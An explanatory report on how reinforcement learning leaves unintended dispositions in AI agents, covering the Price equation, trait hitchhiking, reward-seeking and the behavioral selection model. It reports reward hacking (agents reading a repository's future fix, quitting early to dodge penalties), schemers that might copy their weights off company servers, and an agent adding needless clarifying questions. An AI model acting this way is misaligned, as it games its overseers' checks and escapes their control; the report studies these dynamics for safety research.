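# Predicting and Using the Byproduct Dispositions That Training Leaves in AI Agents

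## What a byproduct disposition is and what would count as predicting one

Suppose a developer trains a software agent to fix bugs and subtracts a little reward for every word the agent writes. Later a user gives the agent a long job with no limit on length, and the agent stops halfway and reports that the work is complete.

The developer wanted cheap bug fixes, not an agent that abandons long jobs. If the habit shows up across many jobs, it is a byproduct disposition, meaning a stable tendency that training produced although its designers did not aim for it. The cause here is a training pressure, which is any feature of training that makes some behaviour more likely to be reinforced. Examples include a penalty for length, a time limit, and the choice of tasks, since an agent trained only on short tasks has had no practice at long ones.

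If such tendencies follow from the training setup in some regular way, a developer could forecast them before the training run. The developer might also be able to use a known tendency to monitor or contain the agent. Whether either is realistic depends on how training works.

### How training shapes an agent

In reinforcement learning, at each step the agent takes an action in its current situation, receives a number called the reward, and moves to the next situation. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. One run from start to finish is an episode. Training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward per episode on average.

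Rewards that arrive late can count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step it is delayed. The total that training tries to raise, counted from step t, is then

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) surveys how language models fit this scheme. The situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length, so its length depends on the policy. The reward usually comes once, at the end, and γ is nearly always 1.

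That last choice, the discount factor γ, can create an incentive for shorter answers. With γ = 1, a correct answer is worth as much after 2,000 tokens as after 1,000. With γ = 0.999, a reward of 1, seen from the first token, shrinks to about 0.37 for the shorter answer and 0.14 for the longer one. A developer who made this change as a technical detail would have penalized length without noticing. In practice, developers who want brevity mostly add an explicit length penalty to the reward.

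Reinforcement learning usually comes after two other stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning then starts from the SFT checkpoint (a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point in training). Often an automatic check scores the final answer, for instance by running a program's tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

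The order matters for byproducts because reinforcement can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces sometimes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how engineers at the AI company Reflection taught their model Beam to decline questions it could not answer. The model declined so rarely that they first had to introduce the behaviour with SFT examples, about two thirds of which were refusals to guess.

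A common method for the reinforcement stage is GRPO, which compares several answers to one prompt. The model writes, say, eight answers, and a grader scores each. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) defines the advantage of answer i as A_i = (r_i − r̄)/(σ + ε), where r_i is its reward, r̄ the group's average reward, σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If three of the eight answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8. The update then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

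### Byproducts, hacks and wrong goals

An update of this kind acts on the whole answer, including parts that had nothing to do with its success. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in training agents to repair software. When the agent wrote a malformed command, the program that ran its commands could return a hint and let the attempt continue. If the attempt then succeeded, training reinforced the malformed command along with the rest of the attempt, although nobody intended it to.

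A less obvious case comes from *DLER* (2025), a study of length limits. Answers could run to 4,000 tokens but settled near 2,000, though nothing in the reward function explained that number. *DLER* traced the result to the training prompts. Early in training, about half of them gave no useful signal, so easy prompts with short answers dominated the learning. When the researchers changed the sampling to keep the signal balanced, answers first shrank and then grew back to fill the limit.

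By contrast, short answers produced by a length penalty are a rewarded behaviour, even if the developer later regrets what was lost in making them short.

Reward hacking is the exploitation of a flaw in the reward. Yang and colleagues give the classic example of a boat-racing game in which the agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled one small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. In a more recent case, Liu and colleagues studied agents working on copies of software projects that still contained each project's later history, including the fix the agent was supposed to write. In one run, the share of attempts in which the agent looked beyond the current version rose from about 5 per cent at step 10 to 99 per cent by step 200, and looking added 0.30 to average reward. Designers intend neither reward hacking nor byproduct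 dispositions. But an agent earns reward directly for hacking, and closing the loophole removes the incentive, whereas a byproduct disposition can grow under a reward with no flaw. Soubki and colleagues distinguish the two for this reason.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. This can happen because several goals fit the training equally well and lead to different behaviour only later. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* contrasts an agent that pursues reward with one that pursues lasting influence over how it behaves once deployed. Both can score well in training. If both are then offered a high reward for a plainly harmful act, the first accepts and the second declines, because accepting would prompt the developers to retrain it. A byproduct disposition doesn't require a goal. For example, an agent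 that skips slow tools may not be trying to achieve anything by skipping them.

The line between a byproduct and a reward hack can blur, as it does for an agent that stops too soon. Liu and colleagues note that when a penalty grows with the share of the budget used, failing early is penalized less. If using the full budget of 100 turns carries a penalty of 0.2, an honest failure that uses every turn scores −0.2, while an attempt that gives up after two turns scores −0.004. On tasks too hard to solve, quitting therefore scores better than trying, and one could fairly call it a hack. Their remedy is to give malformed or cut-off attempts a score of −1. An agent that submitted a useless fix in the correct form on turn two would still escape that score, although their main run had no length penalty and so gave no incentive to quit early. The same habit becomes a byproduct when the agent carries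 it into a job with no penalty for using turns, because nothing there rewards quitting early.

Beam is another borderline case because asking questions was rewarded in one kind of task and appeared as a byproduct in another. Some of Beam's training tasks required the agent to ask a simulated user for missing information. After the agent had trained on these tasks, the engineers noticed unnecessary questions and clarifications in other conversations. They added two penalties to the reward for helpfulness, and the questions became less frequent.

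### Spandrels

Biologists had a version of this discussion decades earlier. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) opens with the dome of St Mark's in Venice, which rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. The builders had no choice about these spaces, because any dome mounted on rounded arches has them. Each of the four spandrels under the dome holds a mosaic of an evangelist with a river-bearer below, fitted so neatly that a visitor might think the space was made for the mosaic.

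Gould and Lewontin criticized colleagues who explained nearly every animal trait as something natural selection had shaped for a purpose. They accepted that *Tyrannosaurus* probably used its tiny front legs for something, but argued that this use does not explain why the legs were tiny. They thought it more likely that the legs shrank as a side effect of growth in the head and hindlimbs.

Few byproducts of training are as inescapable as spandrels. Spandrels follow from geometry, and an architect can point to them on the drawing before construction begins. The 2,000-token plateau, by contrast, disappeared once the researchers sampled their prompts differently.

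### Latency aversion, resource habits and locality

Latency aversion is a tendency to avoid waiting, slow tools or long tasks, even when waiting would give a better result. Many drivers show it when they leave a slow motorway for back roads to keep moving, even though they arrive later. An agent with latency aversion might guess the result of a ten-minute test instead of running it.

A resource habit is a fixed way of using computing time, tokens, memory, energy or money that persists when the costs change. Someone who grew up with a water meter may take short showers for life, even in flats where water is free. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), a study of efficient reasoning, one fine-tuning method put extra weight on the tokens where reasoning should end. The model learned to stop around a certain length, whether or not it had reached an answer, and lost accuracy roughly in proportion to the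 tokens saved.

An agent's resource habits can be wasteful. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained with longer and shorter horizons. On one text-editing task, the agent with the 8K horizon succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds of work, while the 16K agent succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23. The difference in successes is weak evidence, but the difference in effort is more informative. So is the way the 16K agent failed on a second task, where it often had a working script, found a small formatting fault, and broke the script while correcting it. The same persistence helped on tasks where the agent had to recover from mistakes.

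Locality is a tendency to prefer what is near in space, time or the structure of a task. For example, a shopper with this tendency buys everything at the corner shop although the market two streets away is cheaper. A coding agent with it would patch the file that raised the error even when the fault was three files back. Locality in time can look like latency aversion, but it also includes cases that involve no wait, such as an agent giving the latest message more weight than an older, more relevant one.

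### Forecasts, accountings and stories

A disposition is easy to explain once somebody has found it. If the agent stops early, we can attribute that to the length penalty, and if it goes on too long, to training on long tasks. Either explanation may be right, but together they cover anything the agent could have done.

Gould and Lewontin gave an example of this problem. The biologist Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident male was away, once before there were eggs and twice after. The returning male's aggression towards the dummy and towards his own mate declined over the three visits. Barash reasoned that a male has most to fear from a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin replied that the male may simply have recognised the dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing the dummy to a male for the first time after laying, but he did not. Another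 team then repeated the experiment on a related species, found no such behaviour, and concluded that both studies were consistent with evolutionary theory.

The rest of this report distinguishes three kinds of claim. A forecast is a claim that a researcher makes before training, based on the setup, and that could turn out to be wrong. An accounting explains a change using measurements taken during training. A story after the fact is an explanation given after training that doesn't use such measurements.

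*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) derives a forecast about length penalties by hand. Let Acc(L) be accuracy at answer length L, rising until some length L\* and flat from there on. With a penalty of λ per token, the reward is Acc(L) − λL, which is highest where the slope of Acc equals λ. The slope is zero at L\*, so any positive penalty moves the length that maximizes reward below L\* and lowers accuracy. This forecast is about a rewarded behaviour, and it concerns the length that would maximize reward, which training may never reach.

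Obvious forecasts sometimes fail. *The Halt Vector* reports that plain SFT on examples of short reasoning left the length of the model's reasoning unchanged, although one would expect it to shorten. The length did not change because the decision to stop made up only 0.34 per cent of what the training measured.

The Beam engineers made a more ambitious forecast. Before reinforcement learning began, they graded a few dozen groups of answers from the SFT checkpoint and measured how common each behaviour was and how much better or worse it scored than the alternatives. They also fitted one constant, for the speed of learning, on a single completed run. Across 318 runs, the predicted rise in each part of the reward correlated with the actual rise at 0.79. The correlation was 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the best the model could already do in several tries. With the same constant, they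 predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and they used such predictions to suppress unwanted habits such as needless formatting.

This counts as a forecast of what reinforcement learning will do to an existing model, but not as a forecast from a written description of the setup, because someone had to run the model and grade its answers first. The 0.79 measures success at predicting rewards. For misbehaviours, the claim is more modest and covers only the direction of change.

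Soubki and colleagues state that their method, based on an identity from evolutionary biology called the Price equation, is an accounting of what training changed. It requires the model's probabilities from both before and after an update, so it cannot predict that update's effects. The method is still testable, because its estimates could disagree with direct measurements of the trait, and the researchers checked whether they did.

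### Whether the tendency outlives the cost

A second test, however accurate the forecast was, is whether the tendency persists in settings where the original penalty no longer applies. An agent that hurries when delay is penalized and slows down when it isn't has no latency aversion, because it is just responding sensibly to the penalty.

The test is harder to run than it sounds because a penalty in the reward usually doesn't appear in the prompt, so after training nothing indicates to the model that the penalty is gone. Some persistence is therefore almost guaranteed. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that a stronger length penalty shortened answers faster and reduced accuracy more during training, and that the accuracy loss carried over to competition mathematics problems the model had not trained on. This is the easiest kind of persistence to produce, since the problems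 were similar and the model had no sign that length was no longer penalized.

In a more demanding version, the tester tells the agent that the penalty for taking time has changed. Yang and colleagues describe a training method called LCPO that puts a target length in the prompt, so a model can learn that budgets vary. For an agent without such training, the tester can state in the instructions that taking longer carries no penalty and that only a correct result matters. If the agent still skips the ten-minute test, saving time has become a habit.

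## How a trait that earns no reward can spread during training

A developer rewards a coding agent only for fixing bugs. Running the project's full test suite takes ten minutes, but the reward doesn't penalize time. The agent still skips the suite more often as training goes on, possibly because attempts that go straight to the fault tend both to succeed and to skip the suite. Training makes successful attempts more likely, so it would also make skipping more common.

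Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for cases where a trait that the reward does not target grows or declines because it correlates with rewarded behaviour. They measure it with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next.

### The Price equation for a model in training

Take every pair of a prompt and an output that the model could produce. Each pair has a probability P before an update and P′ after it. Each pair also has a trait score s, which in the coding example is 1 if the agent skipped the suite and 0 if it ran it. The trait level T is the average score:

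T = E[s] = Σ P·s

Let w = P′/P, the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. The average of w is Σ P·(P′/P) = Σ P′ = 1, as long as the update gives no probability to outputs that had none before. If the score can also change, from s to s + Δs, the new trait level is

T′ = Σ P′·(s + Δs) = E[w·s] + E[w·Δs]

Now subtract the old level, E[s]. Because E[w] = 1, the difference E[w·s] − E[s] equals E[w·s] − E[w]·E[s], which is the definition of the covariance of w and s. So

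T′ − T = Cov(w, s) + E[w·Δs]

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when the update favours outputs that show the trait. The rest is the transmission term, which covers changes in an output's trait score when the output itself stays the same.

Suppose half of the agent's attempts fix the bug, and the agent skips the test suite in 60 per cent of the successful attempts and 20 per cent of the failed ones. An update then multiplies the probability of every successful attempt by 1.2 and of every failed attempt by 0.8.

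| Attempt | Probability before | w | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug, skipped the suite | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Fixed the bug, ran the suite | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Failed, skipped the suite | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Failed, ran the suite | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Skipping rises by 0.04, from 0.40 to 0.44. The covariance of w and s equals this increase, since E[w·s] is 0.30 × 1.2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.44 and E[w]E[s] is 1 × 0.40 = 0.40.

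If the rates of skipping the suite among successful and failed attempts each stay fixed, the overall rate is 0.20 + 0.40c, where c is the share of attempts that succeed. It levels off at 0.60 once every attempt succeeds. Training can't push it further, because attempts that skip the suite then earn the same reward as those that run it.

The transmission term is zero in this example, as it is for any trait that one can read from the output. A transcript without a test run gets the same score whichever checkpoint produced it. The term matters when researchers measure a trait inside the network, for instance as a direction in its internal activity, because an update can rotate that direction and change the same transcript's score. Similarly, if a developer uses another model to judge transcripts and upgrades the judge halfway through the run, the measured trait level may jump although the agent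 has not changed.

Reward is not a term in the Price equation and acts only through w. The equation holds for any update, including one from supervised fine-tuning. A good match between the Price estimate and the measured change therefore shows that the covariance estimate is accurate, but not why the update favoured those outputs.

Finding out why a trait spread requires an intervention. Soubki and colleagues illustrate hitchhiking with the long-tailed widowbird, whose males grow tail feathers about half a metre long. In the field experiment they describe, Malte Andersson trimmed the tails of some males and glued the feathers onto others, and the males with lengthened tails had more success in mating. The tail therefore looks more like a rewarded trait than a hitchhiker, which makes it an awkward example, but Andersson's method is a good one. A developer could take successful transcripts,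 cut out the test run or splice one in, and grade them again. If the grades stay the same, skipping the test run earns nothing by itself.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

A developer who pools results across prompts can see a correlation that has no effect on training. Suppose half of the bugs are easy and half are hard. The agent fixes all of the easy bugs and none of the hard ones, and it skips the suite on 60 per cent of the easy bugs and 20 per cent of the hard ones. The pooled figures match the table above. But GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, and all attempts at any one prompt earn the same reward, so training reinforces none of them.

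Students of cultural evolution have a tool for this. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) splits the selection term into two parts:

S = Cov(w_g, z_g) + average of Cov(w_ig, z_ig)

Here w_g and z_g are the average fitness and average trait value of a group, and w_ig and z_ig are the fitness and trait value of an individual in that group. A trait can spread because groups that have it do better than other groups, or because individuals that have it do better than others in their own group.

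For a model in training, let each prompt be a group and each possible answer an individual. The probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to 1 both before and after the update, so the average w for every prompt is 1. If the set of prompts is fixed, the group part is therefore zero, and all selection takes place among rival answers to the same prompt. A developer should look for a correlation between a trait and success among those answers.

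### A simulation with exact answers

Soubki and colleagues began with a policy small enough to compute exactly, because nobody can list every output of a language model. The policy is a table of 8,192 adjustable numbers, one for each pairing of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions. At the start, all 16 actions are equally likely.

The researchers gave each pair a hidden quality, drawn at random from a bell curve. Pairs with higher quality were more likely to earn a reward of 1. Each pair also had or lacked a trait that had no effect of its own on reward. The researchers could set how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality, positively or negatively.

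They ran 2,000 GRPO updates with each of five random seeds, using 64 prompts per update and sampling eight actions per prompt. The trait became more common where it correlated positively with quality and less common where the correlation was negative. If no action displayed the trait, its frequency could not change. The reward function was the same in every setting, so a developer who watched only the reward could not have told whether the trait was spreading or dying out.

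The Price estimate followed the trait exactly because the equation is an identity and the researchers could enumerate all 8,192 pairs. Since only a sample is available with a language model, they also tested estimates from sampled pairs. With 64 or more sampled pairs per update, the running total ended within about 0.005 of the true change. With fewer, the error reached 0.024.

The simulation leaves out generalisation. Each prompt has its own row in the table, and nothing the policy learns on one row affects another. A byproduct disposition has to show up in situations outside training, and this policy has no behaviour outside its 512 prompts. The simulation shows that a trait can spread without earning reward, but whether the trait then carries over to new tasks has to be studied in neural networks. Soubki and colleagues went on to apply the same accounting to small language models, tracking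 a tendency to follow users' hints and a set of internal features.

### How the starting checkpoint shapes the outcome

The ceiling of 0.60 in the coding example depends on the assumption that the update multiplies every successful attempt by the same factor. The research group Geodesic has published a toy model in which this assumption fails.

The policy in this model chooses among a few actions. Each action has a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. An update along the exact gradient of average reward changes each logit in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage. Two actions with the same reward have the same advantage, so the logit of the more common one changes more. Geodesic proves that when two actions tie for the highest reward and at least one other action does worse, the ratio of the more common action's probability to the rarer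 one's keeps rising throughout training.

We can test this on the coding example by treating the four rows of the table as four actions, with a reward of 1 for a fix and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.5, so a successful attempt has an advantage of 0.5 (leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which only changes the speed). The push is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 on successful attempts that skip the suite and 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 on those that run it. With a learning rate of 1, a single update raises the overall rate of skipping from 0.40 to about 0.447. If the rates of skipping among successful and failed attempts had each stayed fixed, the same gain in success would have raised the overall rate only to 0.430. Among successful attempts, the share that skip the suite rises from 0.60 to 0.61. This share keeps rising as long as some attempts fail, so skipping ends above the supposed ceiling.

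A language model is much more complicated than four logits, and Geodesic offers the toy model as an aid to intuition, not as proof that the same thing happens in real training. Some support comes from Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), who report in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours that a language model learned in pretraining. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* allows for such effects by adding implicit priors to selection. Implicit priors are all the factors other than selection on behaviour that make some learned tendencies more likely than others, and pretraining is the obvious example.

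A policy's starting point matters less when one action earns more reward than the others. Geodesic considers an agent that can solve 80 per cent of its tasks honestly, or use a hack that always earns full reward. If the two begin equally likely, the policy learns the hack. If the hack begins rare enough, the policy first learns honest work, but with enough further training it switches to the hack, because by then only the hack earns more than the average reward. Under exact gradients, the policy always ends up choosing the action with the highest reward. The starting checkpoint can delay that result, but it determines the final behaviour only when the alternatives earn the same reward. This is often the case for a byproduct disposition, since the reward does not depend on it.

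The same reasoning applies to the internal causes of an action. In another version of the model, Geodesic gives the agent a mixture of internal patterns, two of which succeed equally often in training and lead to different behavior only in new situations. Three runs that started from different mixtures had identical training curves, but only the run that started with more of the well-behaved pattern behaved well outside training. In the coding case, one rule might be to skip the test suite when the fix is obvious, and another to always skip it. If every bug in training has an obvious fix, we can't tell from the reward which rule the agent has learned.

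Chance also plays a part, because real training estimates the gradient from a handful of sampled answers. When Geodesic started simulated runs with two equally rewarded actions at equal probability, some runs drifted towards one action and some towards the other. Small batches and a high learning rate made the runs diverge more.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows how much training runs can diverge. Zhong trained the same small language model 60 times with GRPO, using the same prompts in the same order. The finished models ranged from one that claimed human-like feelings to one that produced hyphenated word salad. This is an extreme case because the model set its own reward by rating each answer from 0 to 9, so a chance event early in training could change the reward as well as the policy. Zhong also used two versions of the rating question, with 30 runs of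 each. Runs with a fixed grader would probably diverge less.

Soubki and colleagues count an untargeted trait as a hitchhiker over a stretch of training if its covariances average to anything other than zero. Luck is a problem for this definition because a trait that grew through a few lucky samples would also qualify, and biologists would call that drift. To claim that a training setup favours a trait, a researcher needs several runs of the same setup in which the trait moves the same way.

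### What more varied training favours

Geodesic's model has a single task, but developers train agents on large collections of tasks and have good reason to make those collections varied. Toshev (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, compared 849 trained models and found that, as the data budget grows, adding new tools and databases helps more than adding more tasks. If variety encourages some byproducts over others, developers will probably get more of those byproducts as they scale up.

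Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has a prediction about which ones. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes in numbers the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The Price equation gives the size of a change and leaves the cause open. The new framework aims at the cause, so that a developer who finds a misaligned trait spreading can alter whatever is spreading it. The researchers checked it empirically across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. It predicts that more varied training, with the amount of computing held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. (An environment is a task setting with its own rules and its own grader.)

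An extreme case makes the prediction plausible. If a developer spreads 1,000 updates evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment is practiced in 10 updates, while a strategy that works in all of them and carries over perfectly is practiced in all 1,000. If the developer used a single environment, both would be practiced in all 1,000.

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, worked through a more detailed toy model. In each attempt, the AI either reasons about what will score well or relies on skills specific to the task. Its skill at each approach improves faster the more often it uses that approach, up to the same maximum for both. Practice in one environment also partly carries over to others, more so if they are similar.

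With one environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it scores better from the start and the local skill does not catch up too quickly. It can also become dominant after starting with an equal or lower score, if it improves fast enough. Adding environments leaves the form of the equations unchanged but increases the effective speed of learning, because learning in each environment carries over to the others. If the skill of pursuing reward carries over better than local skills do, it gains more from each added environment.

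The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to dominate. The boundary at which it dominates is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. So if a developer makes reward-seeking ten times rarer in the starting model, it can still take over once the number of environments grows by some constant factor. The pattern held in simulations where environments differed in their starting skills and learning speeds, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage in skill on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

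The argument could fail at either of those two conditions. One reader of the essay objected that reward-seeking may depend on local skill. An agent that knows its grader wants working code still has to be able to write the code, and thinking about the grader takes effort that could have gone into writing it. The essay assumes that getting better at the task directly does nothing for the reward-seeking approach. It concedes that this is probably unrealistic, but argues that dropping the assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach, since the reward-seeker would then benefit from local skill as well. This answers the point about skill but not the one about extra reasoning, and the essay explicitly sets aside penalties on reasoning length. Under such a penalty, thinking about the grader would have to raise the reward by more than the penalty lowers it. A length penalty might therefore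 hold back reward-seeking while producing a different byproduct, such as stopping early.

Direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an effect that vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce on the open model Olmo 3. *Physics of RL* notes that the toy model could equally describe other patterns of reasoning that lead to reward in a large enough part of training. Stopping as soon as the output looks finished might be one, since an agent can do that without knowing anything about the task.

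Training on varied tasks doesn't always produce general habits. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that when training switches between objectives, the outcome depends on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how much pressure there is to share machinery between them. The model may become a generalist, keep separate policies for separate conditions, or keep switching strategies. An agent that can recognise timed tasks might learn to hurry only on those. One that can't is more likely to hurry on every task, and only that general habit would count as latency aversion.

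### Why accounting for a change does not forecast it

Because w depends on the probabilities after the update, a forecast would require estimating the covariance in advance, for the next update and every later one. The covariance changes as the policy changes.

In the coding example, suppose each update multiplies an attempt's probability by w = 1 + 0.4(r − r̄), where r is its reward and r̄ the average reward. When half of the attempts succeed, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8, as in the table. The change in skipping is 0.4 times the covariance of reward and skipping, which equals 0.4c(1 − c) if the mix within each group is fixed. The covariance is 0.10 when half of the attempts succeed, 0.036 when 90 per cent do, and zero when all do. Extending the first step of 0.04 in a straight line would put skipping at 0.60 after five updates and 1.00 after fifteen, but under the fixed mix it takes longer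 to reach 0.60 and cannot reach 1.00.

The formula 0.4c(1 − c) works only because the mix is fixed and the reward is either 0 or 1. When rewards take many values, the next covariance depends on a three-way average involving the trait and the square of the reward. The covariance after that depends on a four-way average, and so on without end. Fluid dynamics researchers have faced this problem since the nineteenth century, and they call an assumption that ends the sequence early a closure.

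The forecast can depend on the choice of closure. Given the same table, a fixed mix within each group implies that skipping levels off at 0.60, while Geodesic's update rule implies that it goes higher. The Price equation is consistent with both forecasts because it holds for any update.

Soubki and colleagues suggest finding a closure either by adding assumptions about how the policy changes or by proposing a form and testing it by experiment. In their language model runs, the initial correlation between an internal feature and reward generally matched the direction in which the feature moved, but not how far it moved. The Beam engineers' forecast can be read as a practical closure. It assumes that measurements of the SFT checkpoint and one fitted constant are enough to predict the run.

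Another possible way to forecast traits is to extrapolate from early training. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* found across 13 models and 10 training algorithms that the dominant part of the change in a network's parameters moves in a straight line during reinforcement learning. Extending that line from early checkpoints kept more than 96 per cent of reasoning performance and made training up to 2.5 times faster. The same method may not forecast traits accurately, because probabilities flatten out as they approach 0 or 1, so a straight line in the parameters does not give a straight line in behaviour. A rare habit could also depend on the smaller part of the change that the extrapolation leaves out, and performance on reasoning problems would be a poor guide to whether it did.

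Soubki and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty of λ times the trait score from the reward, but the λ needed to cancel selection for the trait changes as the covariance changes. In the coding example, it is the covariance of reward and skipping divided by the variance of skipping, or 0.10/0.24, which is about 0.42. That is large relative to the reward of 1 for a fixed bug. For a model with a success rate of 90 per cent and the same rates of skipping among successes and among failures, it is about 0.15. A developer who left the penalty at 0.42 would by then be training the agent to run the suite whether or not the bug called for it.

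## Causal models of what training selects, tested on reward-seeking

The Price equation can track a trait only after someone has thought to measure it. A developer can count skipped tests at each checkpoint, for example, but first has to suspect that the agent will learn to skip slow tests. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to generate such hypotheses in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They use a causal diagram to look for tendencies that would lead an agent to act in ways that preserve those same tendencies.

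### How the model works

The basic unit is the cognitive pattern, any computation inside the agent that affects its actions. A cleaning robot, for example, might have a circuit that makes it grab whenever it sees trash. A pattern's influence is how much the agent's actions depend on it. One could estimate the circuit's influence by disabling it and measuring how much the probabilities of the robot's actions change. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence.

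In this vocabulary, a motivation is a pattern that pushes the agent towards actions it believes will bring about a particular result, such as long-term power or a closing bracket after every opening bracket. The term doesn't imply that the agent has plans or wishes.

Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a rating from a reward model, a second network that scores answers. In the diagram, arrows run from the agent's actions to the test results and the rating, from those to the reward, and from the reward to the pattern's influence on the deployed agent. Further arrows run from that influence to later consequences, such as long-term power. To assess a candidate pattern, a developer works out what it would make the agent do, then follows the arrows to see how much those actions add to the pattern's influence.

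If an agent is competent, the developer often doesn't need to know exactly how a goal X is causally related to being selected because, in the essay's words, "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". If X causes reward, an agent that pursues X will tend to raise its reward. If X is a consequence of having influence later, a capable agent will secure the influence in order to get X. If X and reward share a cause, the agent may increase that cause.

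When what an agent wants shares a cause with the reward used for training, the fitness of that motive depends on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent wants a high reward number in the log files. If its best option is to pass the tests, both the number in the logs and the reward used for training go up, and training strengthens the motive. If the agent can edit the logs directly, it can raise the number without raising the reward used for training, so training doesn't strengthen the motive.

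Latency aversion could spread by the same route. Suppose a coding agent's reward penalizes tokens but not time. Short attempts use fewer tokens and also finish sooner, so an agent inclined to save time would write less and get more reward, even though the causal diagram has no arrow from time to reward. If the agent can run several commands at once, it can save time without saving tokens, and the selection for saving time weakens or disappears. A developer could draw this diagram before training and make a testable prediction that latency aversion should grow less in agents that can run commands in parallel.

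### Motives that training cannot tell apart

In the coding example, three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum score. Fitness-seekers pursue influence in deployment, or something just upstream of it, such as reward. Schemers pursue something downstream, such as long-term power, and want influence as a means to it. A kludge is a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the best-scoring behaviour in training.

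Reward-seekers and schemers behave differently after training. A reward-seeker will probably keep following whatever resembles its grader, which makes it easier to control. A schemer may abandon good behaviour if it sees a better route to power, such as copying its own weights off the company's servers. Schemers can also fall short of maximum fitness, because a schemer that mistakes a test for a real opportunity exposes its scheming.

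Byproduct dispositions mostly belong in the kludge, a patchwork that can include context-specific rules for what to do rather than what result to achieve. For example, the rule "If the test suite is slow, skip it" has to coincide with reward only on the jobs where it applies. If skipping the tests never lowered reward in training, nothing removed the rule.

Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that kludges will stay very fragmented. Whenever the agent has no local rule for a new kind of task but knows what would score well, training strengthens the general motive that supplied the answer. They compare this to how language models learn general patterns in text more than they memorise passages. They acknowledge, though, that one motive per reward function may be enough if a developer uses only a handful of reward functions.

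The kludge category has a weakness as a forecasting tool. The essay's definition of a motivation is broad enough to describe any behaviour, since one can always posit a motive for the exact action the agent took in that context. Mallen and Shlegeris count this as an advantage, because the same framework covers both goals and reflexes. But it also makes it easy to invent explanations after the fact, so developers can use the model to forecast byproducts only if they name the rule and draw the causal arrows in advance.

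### Implicit priors

Many motives tie for the maximum, and real training stops well short of it. The model therefore needs implicit priors to predict which motive an agent ends up with, just as a conclusion in Bayesian inference depends on the starting probabilities as well as the evidence.

Pretraining still influences many current models after reinforcement learning, because they never tried certain hacks that would have earned reward and so stay closer to the pretrained model than the reward alone would suggest. Simplicity may also favour a single general motive over hundreds of local ones. A third argument is that scheming might be likely simply because a huge number of long-term goals would each lead to it. One reader replied that such counting proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn, and that seems right. Similarly, there are many more ways to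 write a bad program than a good one, but programmers do not choose among them at random.

The essay suggests that training may favour patterns that reach an action with less reasoning. This speed prior sounds as if it should predict latency aversion, and it would favour local rules over motives that require working out what the grader wants. Another reader asked why this counts as a prior, since slowness could hurt a pattern only by lowering its reward. The answer was that a length penalty does work only through reward, but a network can also do only a limited number of sequential computation steps per token, and the training algorithm may favour short computations regardless of reward.

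A developer can remove the pressure created by a length penalty by dropping the penalty, though this doesn't undo the habits it has already produced. Changing the reward can't remove a limit in the architecture, but that limit applies to computation inside the network over fractions of a second. It therefore gives a reason to expect reflexes, but hardly any reason to expect an agent to avoid a ten-minute test.

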